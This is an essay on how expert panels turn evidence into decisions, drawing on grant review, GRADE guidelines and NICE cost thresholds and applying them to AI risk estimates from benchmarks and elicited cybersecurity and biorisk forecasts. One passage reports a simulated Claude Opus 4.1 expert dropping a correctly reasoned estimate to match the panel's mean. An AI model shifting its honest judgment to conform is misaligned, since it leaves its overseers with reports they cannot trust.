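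One way to tell whether panels disagree about facts or values is to ask them separately how likely and serious the harm is, and how much of it is acceptable. The first question has a correct answer, even if nobody knows it yet. If two panels put the chance that a model can help a novice at 20% and 40%, at least one of them is wrong. If both say 30%, but one requires safeguards from 25% upwards and the other from 50%, they disagree about values or about how burdensome the safeguards would be. A verdict of "too risky" doesn't show which kind of disagreement it is. Many of the differences among the chairs in Shah and colleagues' survey were probably about facts, since researchers can count how often allergy tests hurt children.

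Values should also be fairly stable, so a reviewer who cares a lot about privacy should be consistently strict about it. In the 134,991 Norwegian reviews that Hesselberg and colleagues analysed, consistent tendencies of individual reviewers accounted for only 3.1% of the variation in disagreement. Another 24.1% came from the applications, some of which were harder to agree on, and 55.2% was unexplained. The unexplained variation could include real differences of value that show up only on certain applications, as well as tiredness and chance, but the data can't separate them.

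An organiser could test a panel by giving it a disguised version of an old case. If the panel reaches a different verdict on the same evidence, the difference is noise. If it reaches the same verdict, that verdict may rest on a value, but Stark's work suggests that it may also rest on a precedent nobody thought about very hard. The panel should still be able to explain the reason for its verdict.

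Grant reviewers sometimes defend disagreement as a sign of bold ideas that some experts love and others hate. *Do funding applications where peer reviewers disagree have higher citations?* tested this on 227 successful applications. Projects with better average scores earned more citations, but those that had divided the reviewers did no better than others. But all of the applications had scored well enough to win funding, so the boldest ideas may not have been in the sample.

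Even when a panel departs from scores deliberately, it can be hard to tell whether it is correcting them or putting another goal first. *Gender-equal funding rates conceal unequal evaluations* describes a Dutch competition in which men received higher scores than women, but panels funded women with lower scores than men's, which moved €64 million to women. The panels corrected an error if the original scores were biased and put equality ahead of the scores if they weren't, but we can't tell which from the scores alone.

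When panels can't reliably separate the best candidates, some people would stop asking them to. Stafford's *Distributed Peer Review* mentions proposals to choose by lottery among all applications above a certain standard. The same reasoning applies to releasing a dangerous AI model, although nobody would decide that by lottery. If two equally qualified panels could easily disagree about whether a model crosses a threshold, the case is undecided, and a rule set beforehand, such as applying the safeguards until better evidence arrives, is easier to defend than the verdict of whichever panel happened to meet.

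## Clinical guideline panels: from graded evidence to a recommendation

Medicine has gone further than most fields in setting such rules beforehand. Clinical guidelines, which advise on how to treat a condition, are written by panels of doctors, researchers and sometimes patients. Many panels use a system called GRADE (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation). Under GRADE, a panel must first estimate how large a treatment's effect is, then rate its confidence in that estimate, and only then decide what to recommend.

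The effect is expressed as a separate number for each outcome that matters to patients, such as death or a serious side effect. Suppose trials show that a drug multiplies the risk of death by 0.80, with a 95% interval of 0.65 to 0.98. If 200 in every 1,000 severely ill patients would die without the drug, it prevents 200 × (1 − 0.80) = 40 deaths, with an interval of 4 to 70. If 20 in every 1,000 mildly ill patients would die without it, it prevents only 4 deaths, with an interval of 0.4 to 7. The risk of death falls by 20% in both groups, so a panel needs the absolute figures to see how much the benefit differs.

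The panel then rates its certainty in each estimate at one of four levels. *The European Multidisciplinary Evidence‐Based Guideline on Pancreatic Cancer* gives the current definition of each level.

| Certainty | How the true effect compares with the estimate |
| --- | --- |
| High | Close to it |
| Moderate | Probably close, but possibly very different |
| Low | May be very different |
| Very low | Probably very different |

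Randomised trials start at high certainty and other studies of treatments start at low, as Guyatt (2025) explains. *Evidence-Based Clinical Recommendations on the Appropriateness of Prescriptions and Diagnostic Tests*, a guideline on childhood allergies, lists five reasons to lower the rating by one or two levels:

- risk of bias, for example because patients knew which treatment they were getting
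- inconsistency, when studies disagree without a good explanation
- indirectness, when the studies tested different patients, treatments or outcomes from the ones in question
- imprecision, when the interval around the estimate is too wide
- publication bias, when unfavourable studies have probably stayed unpublished.

A panel can also raise the rating of non-randomised evidence if the effect is very large, if larger doses have larger effects, or if the remaining flaws in the studies would have made the effect look smaller than it is.

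Whether an interval is too wide depends on the decision. *Core GRADE 2* (Guyatt, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) has panels compare the effect with the smallest difference that patients would consider important. If that difference is 10 deaths per 1,000, the estimate for severely ill patients is imprecise because its interval includes both trivial and large benefits. The estimate for mildly ill patients is precise enough because even the top of its interval is below 10. The invented AI panel's 82% is also imprecise, because its interval includes values both above and below the 80% threshold.

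### From certainty to a recommendation

Good evidence that a drug works does not settle whether doctors should prescribe it. Panels using GRADE's Evidence to Decision framework must therefore consider several other factors separately. According to the allergy guideline, these include how serious the problem is, the benefits and harms, what patients value, costs, equity between groups, and whether the treatment is acceptable and feasible. An injection that needs refrigeration may be useless to a rural clinic without reliable power. This makes it less feasible, and perhaps less equitable, but doesn't change the estimate of how well it works.

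GRADE has no formula for combining these judgments, so the panel still weighs them as a whole to reach a recommendation. But by then the panel has recorded a view on each criterion, and readers can see which ones determined the outcome.

The panel then makes either a strong or a conditional recommendation (older guidelines call the latter "weak"). In *European society for organ transplantation clinical practice guideline on prevention and treatment*, a strong recommendation is one that almost all informed patients would follow and that health authorities can usually adopt as policy. Most informed patients would follow a conditional recommendation, but a substantial number would not, so doctors should discuss the choice with each patient. A panel can therefore be very sure of a drug's effects and still recommend it only conditionally. For example, if a drug adds three weeks of life but causes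 constant nausea, patients would disagree about whether it was worth taking.

### One recommendation, from table to vote

In January 2006, the World Health Organization (WHO) set out to advise doctors on which drugs to give people with H5N1 bird flu. *Transparent Development of the WHO Rapid Advice Guidelines* (Schünemann, Hill and colleagues, 2007) describes how the panel worked. The panel's 13 voting members included clinicians who had treated H5N1 patients, influenza researchers and specialists in research methods.

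First, the organisers drew up a list of possible outcomes and had people rate their importance from 1 to 9. Outcomes with an average below 4 were dropped. A separate team then searched for evidence and summarised it in tables. Nobody had run a trial on H5N1 patients, so the tables relied on reports of small numbers of cases, animal and laboratory studies, and trials on seasonal flu. The certainty of the evidence was very low for every recommendation, largely because so much of it was indirect.

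Members received the tables about two weeks before a two-day meeting, for which the chair and WHO staff had already drafted recommendations. They could introduce evidence only if the tables had missed it or if it was both new and critical. They would vote only if they could not reach consensus, and afterwards they could change only minor wording and factual errors.

The antiviral drug oseltamivir was one of only two topics that needed a vote. The main objection was that nobody knew whether it would do more good than harm. The arguments for it were that the disease was often fatal and had no alternative treatments, and that the drug might help, seemed to cause serious side effects only rarely, and cost fairly little. One member abstained and another voted for a weak recommendation, but the panel made a strong one.

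Members also found the certainty scale too coarse. The evidence for oseltamivir and the evidence for zanamivir, a similar drug, were both rated "very low", although the panel saw a difference in quality between them. Members asked for the difference to stay on record, though it wasn't clear that it mattered for the decision.

### Strong recommendations on weak evidence

Of the panel's 27 recommendations, 15 were strong, and all of them rested on very uncertain evidence. Current GRADE guidance, *Core GRADE 7* (Guyatt, Vandvik and colleagues, 2025), advises panels to generally make strong recommendations only when certainty is high or moderate, and to make conditional ones when certainty is low, except in special circumstances.

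The oseltamivir decision was arguably a special circumstance. Suppose that half of patients die without treatment, and that the drug has a one-in-five chance of saving 10 of every 100 patients and otherwise saves none. On average, it would save 0.2 × 10 = 2 lives per 100 patients, or 20 per 1,000. If its side effects killed one patient in 1,000, treatment would be much the better choice, even though it would probably save no one. This argument depends on knowing more about the harms than about the benefits. That may have been true of oseltamivir, because many people had taken it for ordinary flu, but the dissenting member could fairly reply that H5N1 patients might react differently.

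Eleven of the 15 strong recommendations advised against a treatment. Recommendations against a treatment are often easier to defend, since a panel doesn't have to prove a drug useless before advising doctors not to use it. But a strong recommendation against an untested drug can deny dying patients a treatment that might have worked.

Other guidelines describe the exceptions more loosely. *Consensus recommendations on perioperative mechanical ventilation strategies* says that clear benefit, minimal risk, low cost or the lack of a safe alternative may justify a strong recommendation despite low certainty. Low cost can't be enough alone, because a cheap treatment that does nothing isn't worth using. "Clear benefit" is also an odd reason, since a panel that is sure of the benefit should not have rated the evidence as low.

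A panel is probably bypassing the framework if its reasons for a strong recommendation would fit almost any treatment, or if it chose the word "strong" mainly to make doctors comply. The bird-flu panel gave specific reasons, and most of them could be checked. A doctor who learned of a better drug, or of serious side effects in H5N1 patients, would know which of the panel's reasons no longer held.

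### What panels talk about

Observers can report what panel members discuss, which may differ from what written frameworks say they should consider. *The "Child Health Evidence Week" and GRADE grid may aid transparency* (Opiyo, Shepperd and colleagues, 2012) describes a Kenyan panel of 70 people that met for five days in 2010 to revise national guidelines for treating sick children. Three observers took notes as the panel heard the evidence on each of 11 topics, discussed it, revised a draft recommendation and voted anonymously.

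| Subject of members' comments | Topics on which it came up (of 11) |
| --- | --- |
| How to interpret the evidence | 11 |
| Other research | 9 |
| What exactly the treatment involved | 9 |
| Feasibility | 8 |
| Their own clinical experience | 6 |
| Quality of the evidence | 5 |
| Local conditions, such as drug resistance | 5 |
| Health workers' values and preferences | 4 |
| Balance of benefits and harms | 3 |

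The panel discussed the balance of benefits and harms least, although it is central to any recommendation. Members may have considered it without mentioning it, and the lack of cost data made some comparisons difficult. Without the notes, readers of the final guideline would not have known how little the panel had said about it.

Panel members cited personal experience more often when the research was weak or when practice already varied between hospitals. In the discussion of asthma, one member cited studies in which the drug aminophylline had done no better than an alternative. Another was reluctant to drop it, convinced that a patient seen the week before had "survived only because of the aminophylline infusion". A single recovery is more vivid than a table of results, but it can't show that the drug saved the patient, who might have survived anyway.

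The panel also rejected a draft recommendation to replace penicillin or ampicillin with oral amoxicillin for severe pneumonia. Oral amoxicillin was cheaper and more convenient, and evidence of moderate certainty suggested that it worked equally well. Opiyo and colleagues think the members probably considered the evidence too indirect. Members had also asked about deaths from severe pneumonia, the need for training and whether patients would take the tablets. Those are legitimate concerns under Evidence to Decision, so the vote doesn't prove that the panel ignored the evidence. Two of the paper's authors had helped to organise the workshop, which may have made them more charitable towards it.

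*Gaining insight into the Clinical Practice Guideline development processes* (Calderón, Rotaeche and colleagues, 2006) describes something closer to bargaining. In a Spanish workshop, 19 guideline experts tried out an early version of GRADE on 12 evidence tables. Each expert graded the tables alone, and then they met to agree on "do it", "probably do it", "probably don't do it" or "don't do it". One expert explained why "do it" was right, then offered to change to "probably do it" if the others preferred. In another exchange, someone announced the same switch, to laughter, and two others said they did not mind switching too.

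The more senior experts had more influence in these meetings. Participants mostly kept their complaints about GRADE for the smaller discussion groups held afterwards, where they called it confusing and worried about its subjectivity. In a questionnaire, 89.5% disagreed that GRADE generally avoids subjective decisions. Some participants also distrusted evidence tables prepared by others, because they couldn't tell which studies were missing or why. The seven assessors on the invented AI panel would have the same difficulty if they received only coded ratings of the transcripts.

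The workshop was a short exercise with a new, translated system, and no patient's treatment depended on it. Still, the bargaining shows that a group can change a grade without anyone changing their mind about the evidence.

### Rating twice

The RAND/UCLA method makes such bargaining less useful, because members don't have to agree. The panel, often nine people, receives a review of the research and a long list of specific cases, such as an operation for a patient of a certain age with certain symptoms. Each member privately rates how appropriate the treatment is in each case, from 1 (the harms greatly outweigh the benefits) to 9 (the benefits greatly outweigh the harms). The members then meet, see the spread of ratings, discuss the cases and rate them again in private.

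A fixed rule turns the second ratings into a verdict. A treatment is appropriate if the median is 7 to 9, inappropriate if it is 1 to 3, and uncertain if it is in between. It is also uncertain if the panel is split, which for nine members usually means at least three ratings of 1 to 3 and at least three of 7 to 9. If the ratings are 2, 2, 3, 7, 7, 7, 8, 8 and 9, the median of 7 alone would make the treatment appropriate, but the verdict is "uncertain" because three members thought it harmful.

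The second ratings may still differ from another panel's. Members rate privately after a discussion, as they do at the NIH, and in the filmed NIH panels such discussions produced agreement within panels but not between them. Giving the same cases to a separate panel that has had no contact with the first is a good test of the method's reliability.

The single scale also loses some of what GRADE records. A rating of 5 could come from a doctor who is sure that the benefits and harms are about equal, or from one who does not know how they compare.

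### A panel with a headline number

England's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) decides which new treatments the National Health Service (NHS) should fund. Its committees weigh many kinds of evidence, including patients' experience, but they also have one number that applies to almost every treatment, the cost per quality-adjusted life year (QALY).

One QALY is a year of life in full health. To adjust for quality, researchers ask patients about mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain, and anxiety or depression. NICE explains that a model based on the general public's views of different states of health then converts the answers into a single value. A year at a value of 0.6 counts as 0.6 QALYs. The cost per QALY gained, formally the incremental cost-effectiveness ratio, is

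(cost of new treatment − cost of current treatment) / (QALYs with new treatment − QALYs with current treatment)

Suppose patients on the current treatment live for four years with a quality of life of 0.5, which gives 2 QALYs and costs £10,000. On a new drug they live for five years at 0.6, which gives 3 QALYs and costs £40,000. The drug therefore costs £30,000 per QALY gained. (A real calculation would also give less weight to costs and benefits in later years.) If the quality of life on the drug were 0.55 instead of 0.6, the gain would be only 0.75 QALYs, and the drug would cost £40,000 per QALY gained. A small change in how patients fill in a questionnaire can thus move a drug from the middle of NICE's acceptable range to well above it.

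That range has been £25,000 to £35,000 since spring 2026, up from £20,000 to £30,000. The NICE (2022) manual, since updated for the new range, sets no precise maximum. Below £25,000, the committee normally recommends a treatment that works, and if it refuses, it has to explain its doubts about the economic model or the ratio. Above £25,000, it must consider how certain the ratio is, whether the treatment has benefits that QALYs don't capture, and how the treatment affects health inequalities. Above £35,000, the committee needs an increasingly strong case on these points.

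Some departures follow a formula. If a disease deprives patients of at least 85% of the QALYs they could otherwise expect, or at least 12 QALYs in total, NICE can multiply the QALY gain from treatment by 1.2. At 95% or 18 QALYs, the multiplier is 1.7. If people of the same age in the general population would expect 15 QALYs, the patients in the example lose 13, or 87%, so the 1.2 multiplier applies. The weighted gain is 1.2 QALYs, and the cost per QALY falls from £30,000 to £25,000. Treatments for very rare diseases have a separate limit of £100,000 per QALY, which can rise to £300,000 if the benefit is exceptionally large.

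Both this and the range itself are value judgments expressed as numbers. The UK government (2026) gave ministers a limited power to set the standard threshold. In theory, the threshold should reflect the health the NHS could have bought with the same money. *Caveat emptor NICE*, a 2015 critique, cites an estimate of only about £13,000 per QALY. If that is right, when the NHS spends £30,000 to gain one QALY, other patients lose about 2.3 QALYs.

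A cost-effectiveness estimate can outweigh strong clinical evidence. In draft guidance from September 2026, NICE accepted that lenacapavir, a twice-yearly injection, prevents HIV better than existing preventive pills, but rejected it as poor value (Bone, 2026, *NICE rejects long-acting HIV prevention treatment lenacapavir for NHS use*).

### How well the number predicts the verdict

Dakin, Devlin and colleagues (2014), in *The influence of cost-effectiveness and other factors on NICE decisions*, examined 763 decisions that NICE had published by the end of 2011. Drug companies paid for the study. Where a usable cost-effectiveness ratio was available, the ratio alone correctly predicted 82% of decisions. A range of other factors alone predicted 73.1%, and adding them to the ratio raised accuracy only to 84.7%.

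NICE was also more generous than its stated range implied. A treatment had an even chance of rejection at about £40,000 per QALY, when the range was still £20,000 to £30,000. In one version of the analysis, that even-chance point was about £46,000 for cancer and £20,000 for respiratory disease. The reason for this difference is unclear, and it may reflect which treatments reached NICE more than the committees' preferences.

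The 82% figure makes the committees look more mechanical than they were. It leaves out 161 decisions (21% of the total) that they made on clinical grounds, or for lack of clinical evidence, without considering cost-effectiveness. Nearly half of the decisions with usable ratios had more than one ratio that could have affected the outcome. Dakin and colleagues suspect that about two-thirds of their wrong predictions came from not knowing which ratio the committee had relied on.

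Accuracy is also a poor measure when most verdicts are the same. NICE now recommends 91% of the treatments it evaluates, so always guessing "yes" would beat the 82% accuracy without using any ratio.

The committee chooses the ratio it considers "most plausible", as the manual puts it, after hearing from the company, outside analysts, doctors and patients. If members doubt that a drug's benefits will last, they can assume the benefits fade, which raises the ratio before they compare it with the threshold. Researchers who predict the verdict from that ratio are therefore partly predicting the committee's judgment from its own earlier judgment.

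This can lead a committee to count the same doubt twice. The ABPI, the drug industry's trade body, made this complaint in *Reviewing implementation in practice of the NICE Health Technology Evaluation Manual* (2025). In the invented example, a cautious committee might assume a quality of life of 0.55, which raises the ratio to £40,000, and then insist on the bottom of the range because the quality of life is uncertain. The complaint is reasonable, although the ABPI's members would benefit from higher limits.

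Other studies of NICE's decisions are small. *A comparative analysis of health technology assessment decision-making for cancer drugs* found that NICE was more likely to approve a drug if its trials had a low risk of bias. The odds of approval were about five times those for drugs with high-risk trials, though the interval ran from 1.2 to 24. Drugs with cost-effectiveness ratios above £30,000 were more likely to be rejected, but this result just missed statistical significance. Adalsteinsson and Toumi, in *Benefits of probabilistic sensitivity analysis*, reviewed 31 appraisals in which analysts had rerun the economic model many times with different plausible inputs. NICE tended to recommend a treatment if it was cost-effective in at least 40% of the runs.

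In *How Have NICE Committees Applied the New Cost Effectiveness Thresholds*, Bean, Monteil and Hewitt compared 12 positive decisions since April 2026 with 13 from a year earlier. Four of the 12 were at the upper end of the new range or above it, compared with two of the 13. Committees may be using the higher limit, but a difference of two decisions is very weak evidence.

### What carries over to AI assessment

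An AI panel could rate the certainty of its evidence separately from the risk, as GRADE does. The 82% score would get a low certainty rating, partly for imprecision but more for indirectness, which is close to what AI evaluators call the inference gap. The panel would at least have to state how much it had lowered its certainty in the score because of indirectness.

The biggest difference from AI assessment is that medicine has trials with measured outcomes. Researchers can give a drug to half a group and count the deaths in each half. An AI trial can compare novices who use a model with novices who don't, but only on a harmless practice task. A drug also stays the same after its trial, while a developer may replace the model or connect it to new tools before the results are out.

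The bird-flu panel may be a better guide for AI panels than NICE, because it also faced a severe potential harm with little time and no direct trials. Its reasoning supports adopting safeguards on weak evidence if they require few resources and do little damage. The case is weaker for more burdensome measures such as a long delay, which could also hold up useful medical research.

AI panels also have no common unit like the QALY for comparing the benefits of a release with its possible harms. They could invent one, but NICE needed public surveys to value QALYs and a political decision on how much to pay for each. An AI panel that set its limit at a 25% risk would be making a similar choice, probably with less authority.

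Conditional recommendations are also hard to apply to AI. In medicine, they leave the decision to the patient who will bear the consequences, whereas the possible victims of a misused AI model have no say in its release. A closer parallel is NICE's managed access, which lets patients have a promising medicine for up to five years while researchers collect the missing evidence. A developer could offer a model to a limited group of users while trials continue. However, NICE can stop new patients from getting a medicine if the results are disappointing, but a developer can't take back model weights it has published.

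## Turning benchmark results into risk estimates by expert panel

A panel that sets its limit at a 25% risk can't apply that limit to a benchmark score until someone converts the score into a risk estimate. Most frontier developers avoid this conversion by tying safeguards to a model's capabilities rather than to expected harm. In *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) asked a panel of cybersecurity experts to attempt the conversion.

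The panel considered one step in a criminal group's attack on a large company, when the group has got past the first defences and needs working malware. Forecasters in another study had estimated that the group would have a 25% chance of success at this step without AI. The experts estimated the chance if the group had full use of a language model, first for a weak model and then for stronger ones.

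The researchers described each model's ability using Cybench, a benchmark of 40 security puzzles. Each puzzle comes with the time the fastest human team took to solve it. The researchers chose five puzzles, with times of 7 minutes, 42 minutes, and roughly 2, 4 and 5½ hours. For each one, the experts had to assume it was the hardest puzzle the model could solve.

The experts followed a very quick version of the IDEA protocol, with 15 minutes per puzzle: 7.5 to read about it and write down an estimate, 5 to discuss it in their group, and 2.5 to revise. The researchers invited 20 experts, and 11 accepted. Two of the 11 couldn't attend and two left after the first hour, so seven answered every question. The researchers then dropped the answers of two people who had misunderstood what they were estimating. The published table has seven people's estimates for the first two puzzles and five people's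 for the last three.

The experts put the group's chance of success at 30–35% for the models available in early 2025 and at 40–65% for a model that could solve everything in Cybench.

Some participants said afterwards that they had felt pulled to raise their estimate each time, because the puzzles came in order of difficulty. Estimates should rise if harder puzzles indicate more dangerous models, but they would also rise if people felt that each answer ought to be higher than the last. The pull can't have been overwhelming, since two of the five remaining experts gave a lower estimate for the third puzzle than for the second. One of them thought the third was more tedious than clever. Giving each expert the puzzles in a different order would help to separate the two explanations.

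### One puzzle, two groups

The experts worked in two groups, which held separate discussions. On the second puzzle, they gave these estimates of the criminals' chance of success.

| | First estimates (%) | Revised estimates (%) | Mean before | Mean after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Group A | 55, 40, 35, 42 | 45, 41, 35, 45 | 43.0 | 41.5 |
| Group B | 27, 25.1, 30 | 27, 28, 28 | 27.4 | 27.7 |

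The distance between the highest and lowest estimates fell from 20 points to 10 in Group A and from about 5 points to 1 in Group B. But the gap between the two groups' means only shrank from 15.6 points to 13.8. Similarly, in the filmed grant panels, agreement increased within each panel but not between panels.

On later puzzles, the groups moved further apart.

| Fastest human solution | Group A, final mean | Group B, final mean | Gap |
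| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 7 minutes | 28% | 27% | 1 point |
| 42 minutes | 42% | 28% | 14 points |
| 2 hours 3 minutes | 39% | 30% | 9 points |
| 4 hours 4 minutes | 58% | 33% | 25 points |
| 5 hours 30 minutes | 72% | 38% | 34 points |

On the fourth puzzle, discussion widened the gap from 18 points to 25, mostly because one member of Group A went from 40% to 55%.

The final estimates for the hardest puzzle average 58%, but nobody gave that estimate. All three remaining members of Group A said 70% or more, and both remaining members of Group B said 38%. The average also depends on who happened to stay. With two people from Group A and three from Group B, it would have been about 52%.

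### Two ways to read a hard puzzle

Each group settled on its own reason. Group A thought that many criminal groups have limited technical skill, so a model that could solve hard puzzles would help them a lot. Its members also found that the hardest puzzles resembled real work. Group B thought that a puzzle is a tidy, isolated problem, whereas a real operation involves many messy problems that affect each other. Its members added that few people know how to get the best results from a language model.

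Both arguments are reasonable, and running more puzzles would not show which is right. Everyone had the same information about what the model could do but disagreed about what it meant outside the test, which is the inference gap. Group B's estimates for a model that can solve only a seven-minute puzzle and one that can solve a five-and-a-half-hour puzzle differed by 11 points, while the two groups' estimates for the hardest puzzle differed by 34 points.

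One expert in Group B recorded that, after discussion, they decided to pay less attention to whether a puzzle was hard and more to whether it was "representative of a real network environment". A discussion can therefore change how an expert interprets every later score, even if it barely changes their current estimate.

The study is too small to show that discussion caused the split. If people's opinions had nothing to do with their group, the three lowest of seven first estimates on the second puzzle would all come from the group of three only 1 time in 35. That suggests the discussion of the first puzzle may already have had an effect. But the researchers had assigned people to groups partly by employer, not purely at random, and by the last puzzle, with five people left, an equally clean split would occur by chance 1 time in 10. This sample also can't be used to determine whether the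 true figure is nearer 38% or 72%. Murray and colleagues suggest treating Group B's estimates as a lower bound, but cautious experts can still overestimate.

The study's two small groups are enough to show that qualified people can reach very different risk estimates from the same benchmark result. Much of the disagreement may come from the question itself. Participants asked how good the company's defences were, how long the criminals had and how well they could use a language model. It wasn't clear whether the model could solve the puzzle every time or only once in several attempts. Some participants pointed out that a puzzle may take humans hours because it is tedious or depends on an obscure fact.

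Murray and colleagues recommend tests that more closely resemble the real task, such as trials that compare people working with and without a model. They also suggest combining tests with different weaknesses. If a puzzle benchmark lacks the messiness of the real task and a simulated company network lacks its time pressure, a model's success on both is stronger evidence of its ability than success on two sets of puzzles.

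### From one step to a yearly loss

Malware is only one part of an attack. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, explain how to build an estimate of total harm from many such parts. For one type of attack, the formula is roughly

yearly damage = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

An attack's chance of success is the product of the chances of passing each stage, given success at the previous one. Researchers first estimate every factor for a world without AI. Experts then estimate how each factor would change if attackers had a model that could solve a given benchmark task.

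A panel's readers can compare an estimate in dollars directly with a regulator's limit. Such an estimate is also easier to prove wrong. If a panel predicts that damage will rise tenfold and it doesn't, the mistake is clear, whereas a prediction of "significantly" more damage is hard to refute.

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to nine types of attack, from amateur phishing to state espionage. Human experts estimated the effect of AI on only one of them, ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized firms. The researchers approached 43 experts and nine took part. Each expert had to answer the IDEA protocol's four questions for ten factors at five levels of difficulty, which meant answering them 50 times in each of two rounds.

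Some answers suggest that the experts found this difficult. One expert, who had apparently overlooked the baseline, put a factor at a third of its value without AI. Another gave the same estimate at every level of difficulty. The experts' estimates varied much more for quantities, such as the number of attackers, than for probabilities, perhaps because a probability can't go above 100%.

The researchers also checked whether experts gave wider ranges when their estimates were far from the group's average, as people might if they took the disagreement seriously. The correlation averaged 0.38 but ranged from 0.08 for one expert to 0.8 for another. A low correlation can be reasonable, since an expert who knows something the others don't has good reason to be confident in an unusual estimate.

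For the other eight types of attack, the researchers used simulated experts. They gave a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, descriptions of five imaginary specialists and had it answer as each of them. A human expert then checked the results for implausible values. On the ransomware scenario, which both human and simulated experts estimated, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the humans' on average and never more than 15% away. Their estimates of quantities were as much as 70% lower.

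Multiplying the factors compounds such differences. If one panel's estimate for each of four factors is 1.5 times another's, its estimate of total damage is about five times as large (1.5⁴). In the ransomware scenario, the human experts' predicted increase in total risk could be more than ten times the simulated experts'.

In two of the nine scenarios, the models of late 2025 appeared to make attackers less dangerous than having no AI at all. One reason was that the simulated experts expected unreliable tools to slow down skilled attackers. The other was a side effect of how the researchers turned ranges into averages. For quantities, they used a distribution whose mean is

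(lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) / 6

Suppose the lowest, most likely and highest values without AI are 5, 10 and 60, which gives a mean of 17.5. A simulated expert then raises the most likely value to 12 but narrows the range to between 8 and 16. The mean falls to 12, so the risk appears to drop even though the most likely value rose. The simulated experts often gave narrower, more symmetrical ranges than the baseline had, and a reader who saw only the final dollar figure would not notice the change in range.

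Murray and colleagues sensibly advise against using their exact figures for decisions and think comparisons between scenarios are more useful. But the simulated experts' narrow ranges could distort those comparisons too, because they affect some scenarios more than others.

### Does predicting benchmark scores validate a risk estimate?

If simulated experts were reliable, a panel could ask thousands of questions in an afternoon and repeat them whenever new evidence arrived. *Scalable Delphi* (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026) tests panels of five simulated experts and reports correlations of 0.91 to 0.98 with the truth for the two leading models it used, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1.

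Lorenz and Fritz tested the panels' estimates against known benchmark scores. They hid one AI system's score, showed the panel the scores and descriptions of the other systems, and asked it to estimate the missing score. On three cybersecurity benchmarks, the panels' average error was about 4.5 to 6 percentage points, compared with 12 to 20 points from averaging the other systems' scores. When the researchers removed the names of the systems and the benchmark, the panels' estimates correlated weakly or negatively with the actual scores, so the panels were relying on knowledge of the systems and not just on patterns in the numbers.

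That is a good result for predicting scores, but it doesn't test the inference gap between scores and risk. Groups A and B could both have predicted every model's Cybench score perfectly and still disagreed by 34 points about the malware.

Lorenz and Fritz treat accuracy on benchmark scores as a condition that any trustworthy panel should meet, but accept that none of their tests can give final proof. Failing would be much stronger evidence against a panel than passing would be in its favor. Suppose a panel has a 50% chance of being good at estimating risk, and that 95% of good panels would pass the test, as would 80% of bad ones. By Bayes' rule, passing raises the probability that the panel is good only to 54%.

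Agreement with human experts is closer to what a risk panel needs, so Lorenz and Fritz also reran both studies by SaferAI, the organisation behind the malware pilot and the nine attack models. In the malware study, GPT-5.1's estimates were on average 5.0 points from Group A's, while the two human groups were 16.6 points apart. Opus 4.1's estimates were 12.8 points from Group A's and generally higher. Nobody knows which human group was right, so agreeing with Group A, and therefore disagreeing with Group B, doesn't show that a model's estimates are accurate.

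The differences were much bigger in the ransomware study. The table below lists the panels' median estimates for a model that could solve the hardest puzzle. The last row is the product of the medians, which is only a rough estimate of the total.

| | Without AI | Human experts | GPT-5.1 | Opus 4.1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Attackers | 10 | 30 | 27 | 175 |
| Attempts per attacker each year | 200 | 400 | 310 | 900 |
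| Attempts in total | 2,000 | 12,000 | 8,370 | 157,500 |

Opus 4.1's figures imply about 13 times as many attacks as the human experts' do. Its written reasons don't explain the difference. Both simulated panels mention the same limits on growth, such as law enforcement and a crowded criminal market, about equally often. They differ over how high those limits are, and the written reasons give no basis for choosing between them.

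In another case, the reasons did help. The experts' worksheet listed a 30% ransom payment rate and an average payment of $550,000 among victims who pay. The experts then had to estimate the average ransom across all successful attacks. The human experts started from $550,000, as the researchers wanted. Four of the five simulated experts on each panel started from 30% of that, or $165,000, which is arguably the more literal reading. If the payment rate also appears elsewhere in the risk model, the simulated experts' reading counts it twice.

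Only one Opus 4.1 expert had read the question as intended. It first estimated $575,000, but cut this to $275,000 after seeing that the panel's mean was $254,000, explaining, "I was an outlier on the high side for ransom." The pressure to conform that concerned Sackman can evidently affect simulated experts too. The expert's GPT-5.1 counterpart kept its estimate and correctly suggested that the others had interpreted the question differently. When Lorenz and Fritz rewrote the question, every simulated expert's estimate for the weakest model was within 6% of $550,000.

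Simulated panels are cheap to run, which made this easy to discover and correct. Five simulated experts on one model shouldn't be counted as five separate opinions, though the low cost makes that tempting. On the ransomware questions, different personas on the same model differed by only 2.4 points on average, and by 0.5 after they had seen a summary of the panel's views. The same persona on two different models differed by 4.8 points before seeing the summary and 4.4 afterwards. An organiser who wants a second opinion should therefore use a second model, and should give little weight to agreement among personas on the first.

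### A benchmark that arrived early

In biological risk, experts have instead estimated total harm directly from a benchmark result. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 experienced forecasters estimated the chance that humans would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The experts' median estimate was 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI could match a top team of virologists on a test of troubleshooting laboratory problems.

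The experts also estimated the effect of safeguards. If AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus, their median estimate of the risk was 1.25%. It fell to 0.4% if AI companies also protected their models against misuse and the law required DNA suppliers to screen customers and orders. A panel that estimates only capability would miss this effect, which was about as large as the effect of the capability itself.

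Most participants expected AI to match the virologists only after 2030. OpenAI's o3 model did so by April 2025, within months of the survey.

A forecaster who puts the risk at 0.3% overall and 1.5% if AI passes the test must put the chance of passing at 20% or less, because 20% of 1.5% is already 0.3%. Once AI had passed the test, the overall estimate should have risen towards 1.5%. Yet when the institute later surveyed 77 people about a similar outbreak in 2028, the median was again 0.3%, even though this survey also counted outbreaks that cost at least $1 trillion, whatever the number of deaths.

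The two surveys had different participants, and the second group may have expected better safeguards. Some may not have heard about o3's result. The test may also have seemed less alarming after a model had passed it and no epidemic had followed. Whatever the reason, a panel that says "a score above 80% would worry us" may not be worried when a model reaches that score, which is another reason to decide on the response beforehand.

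### Checking the experts against a trial

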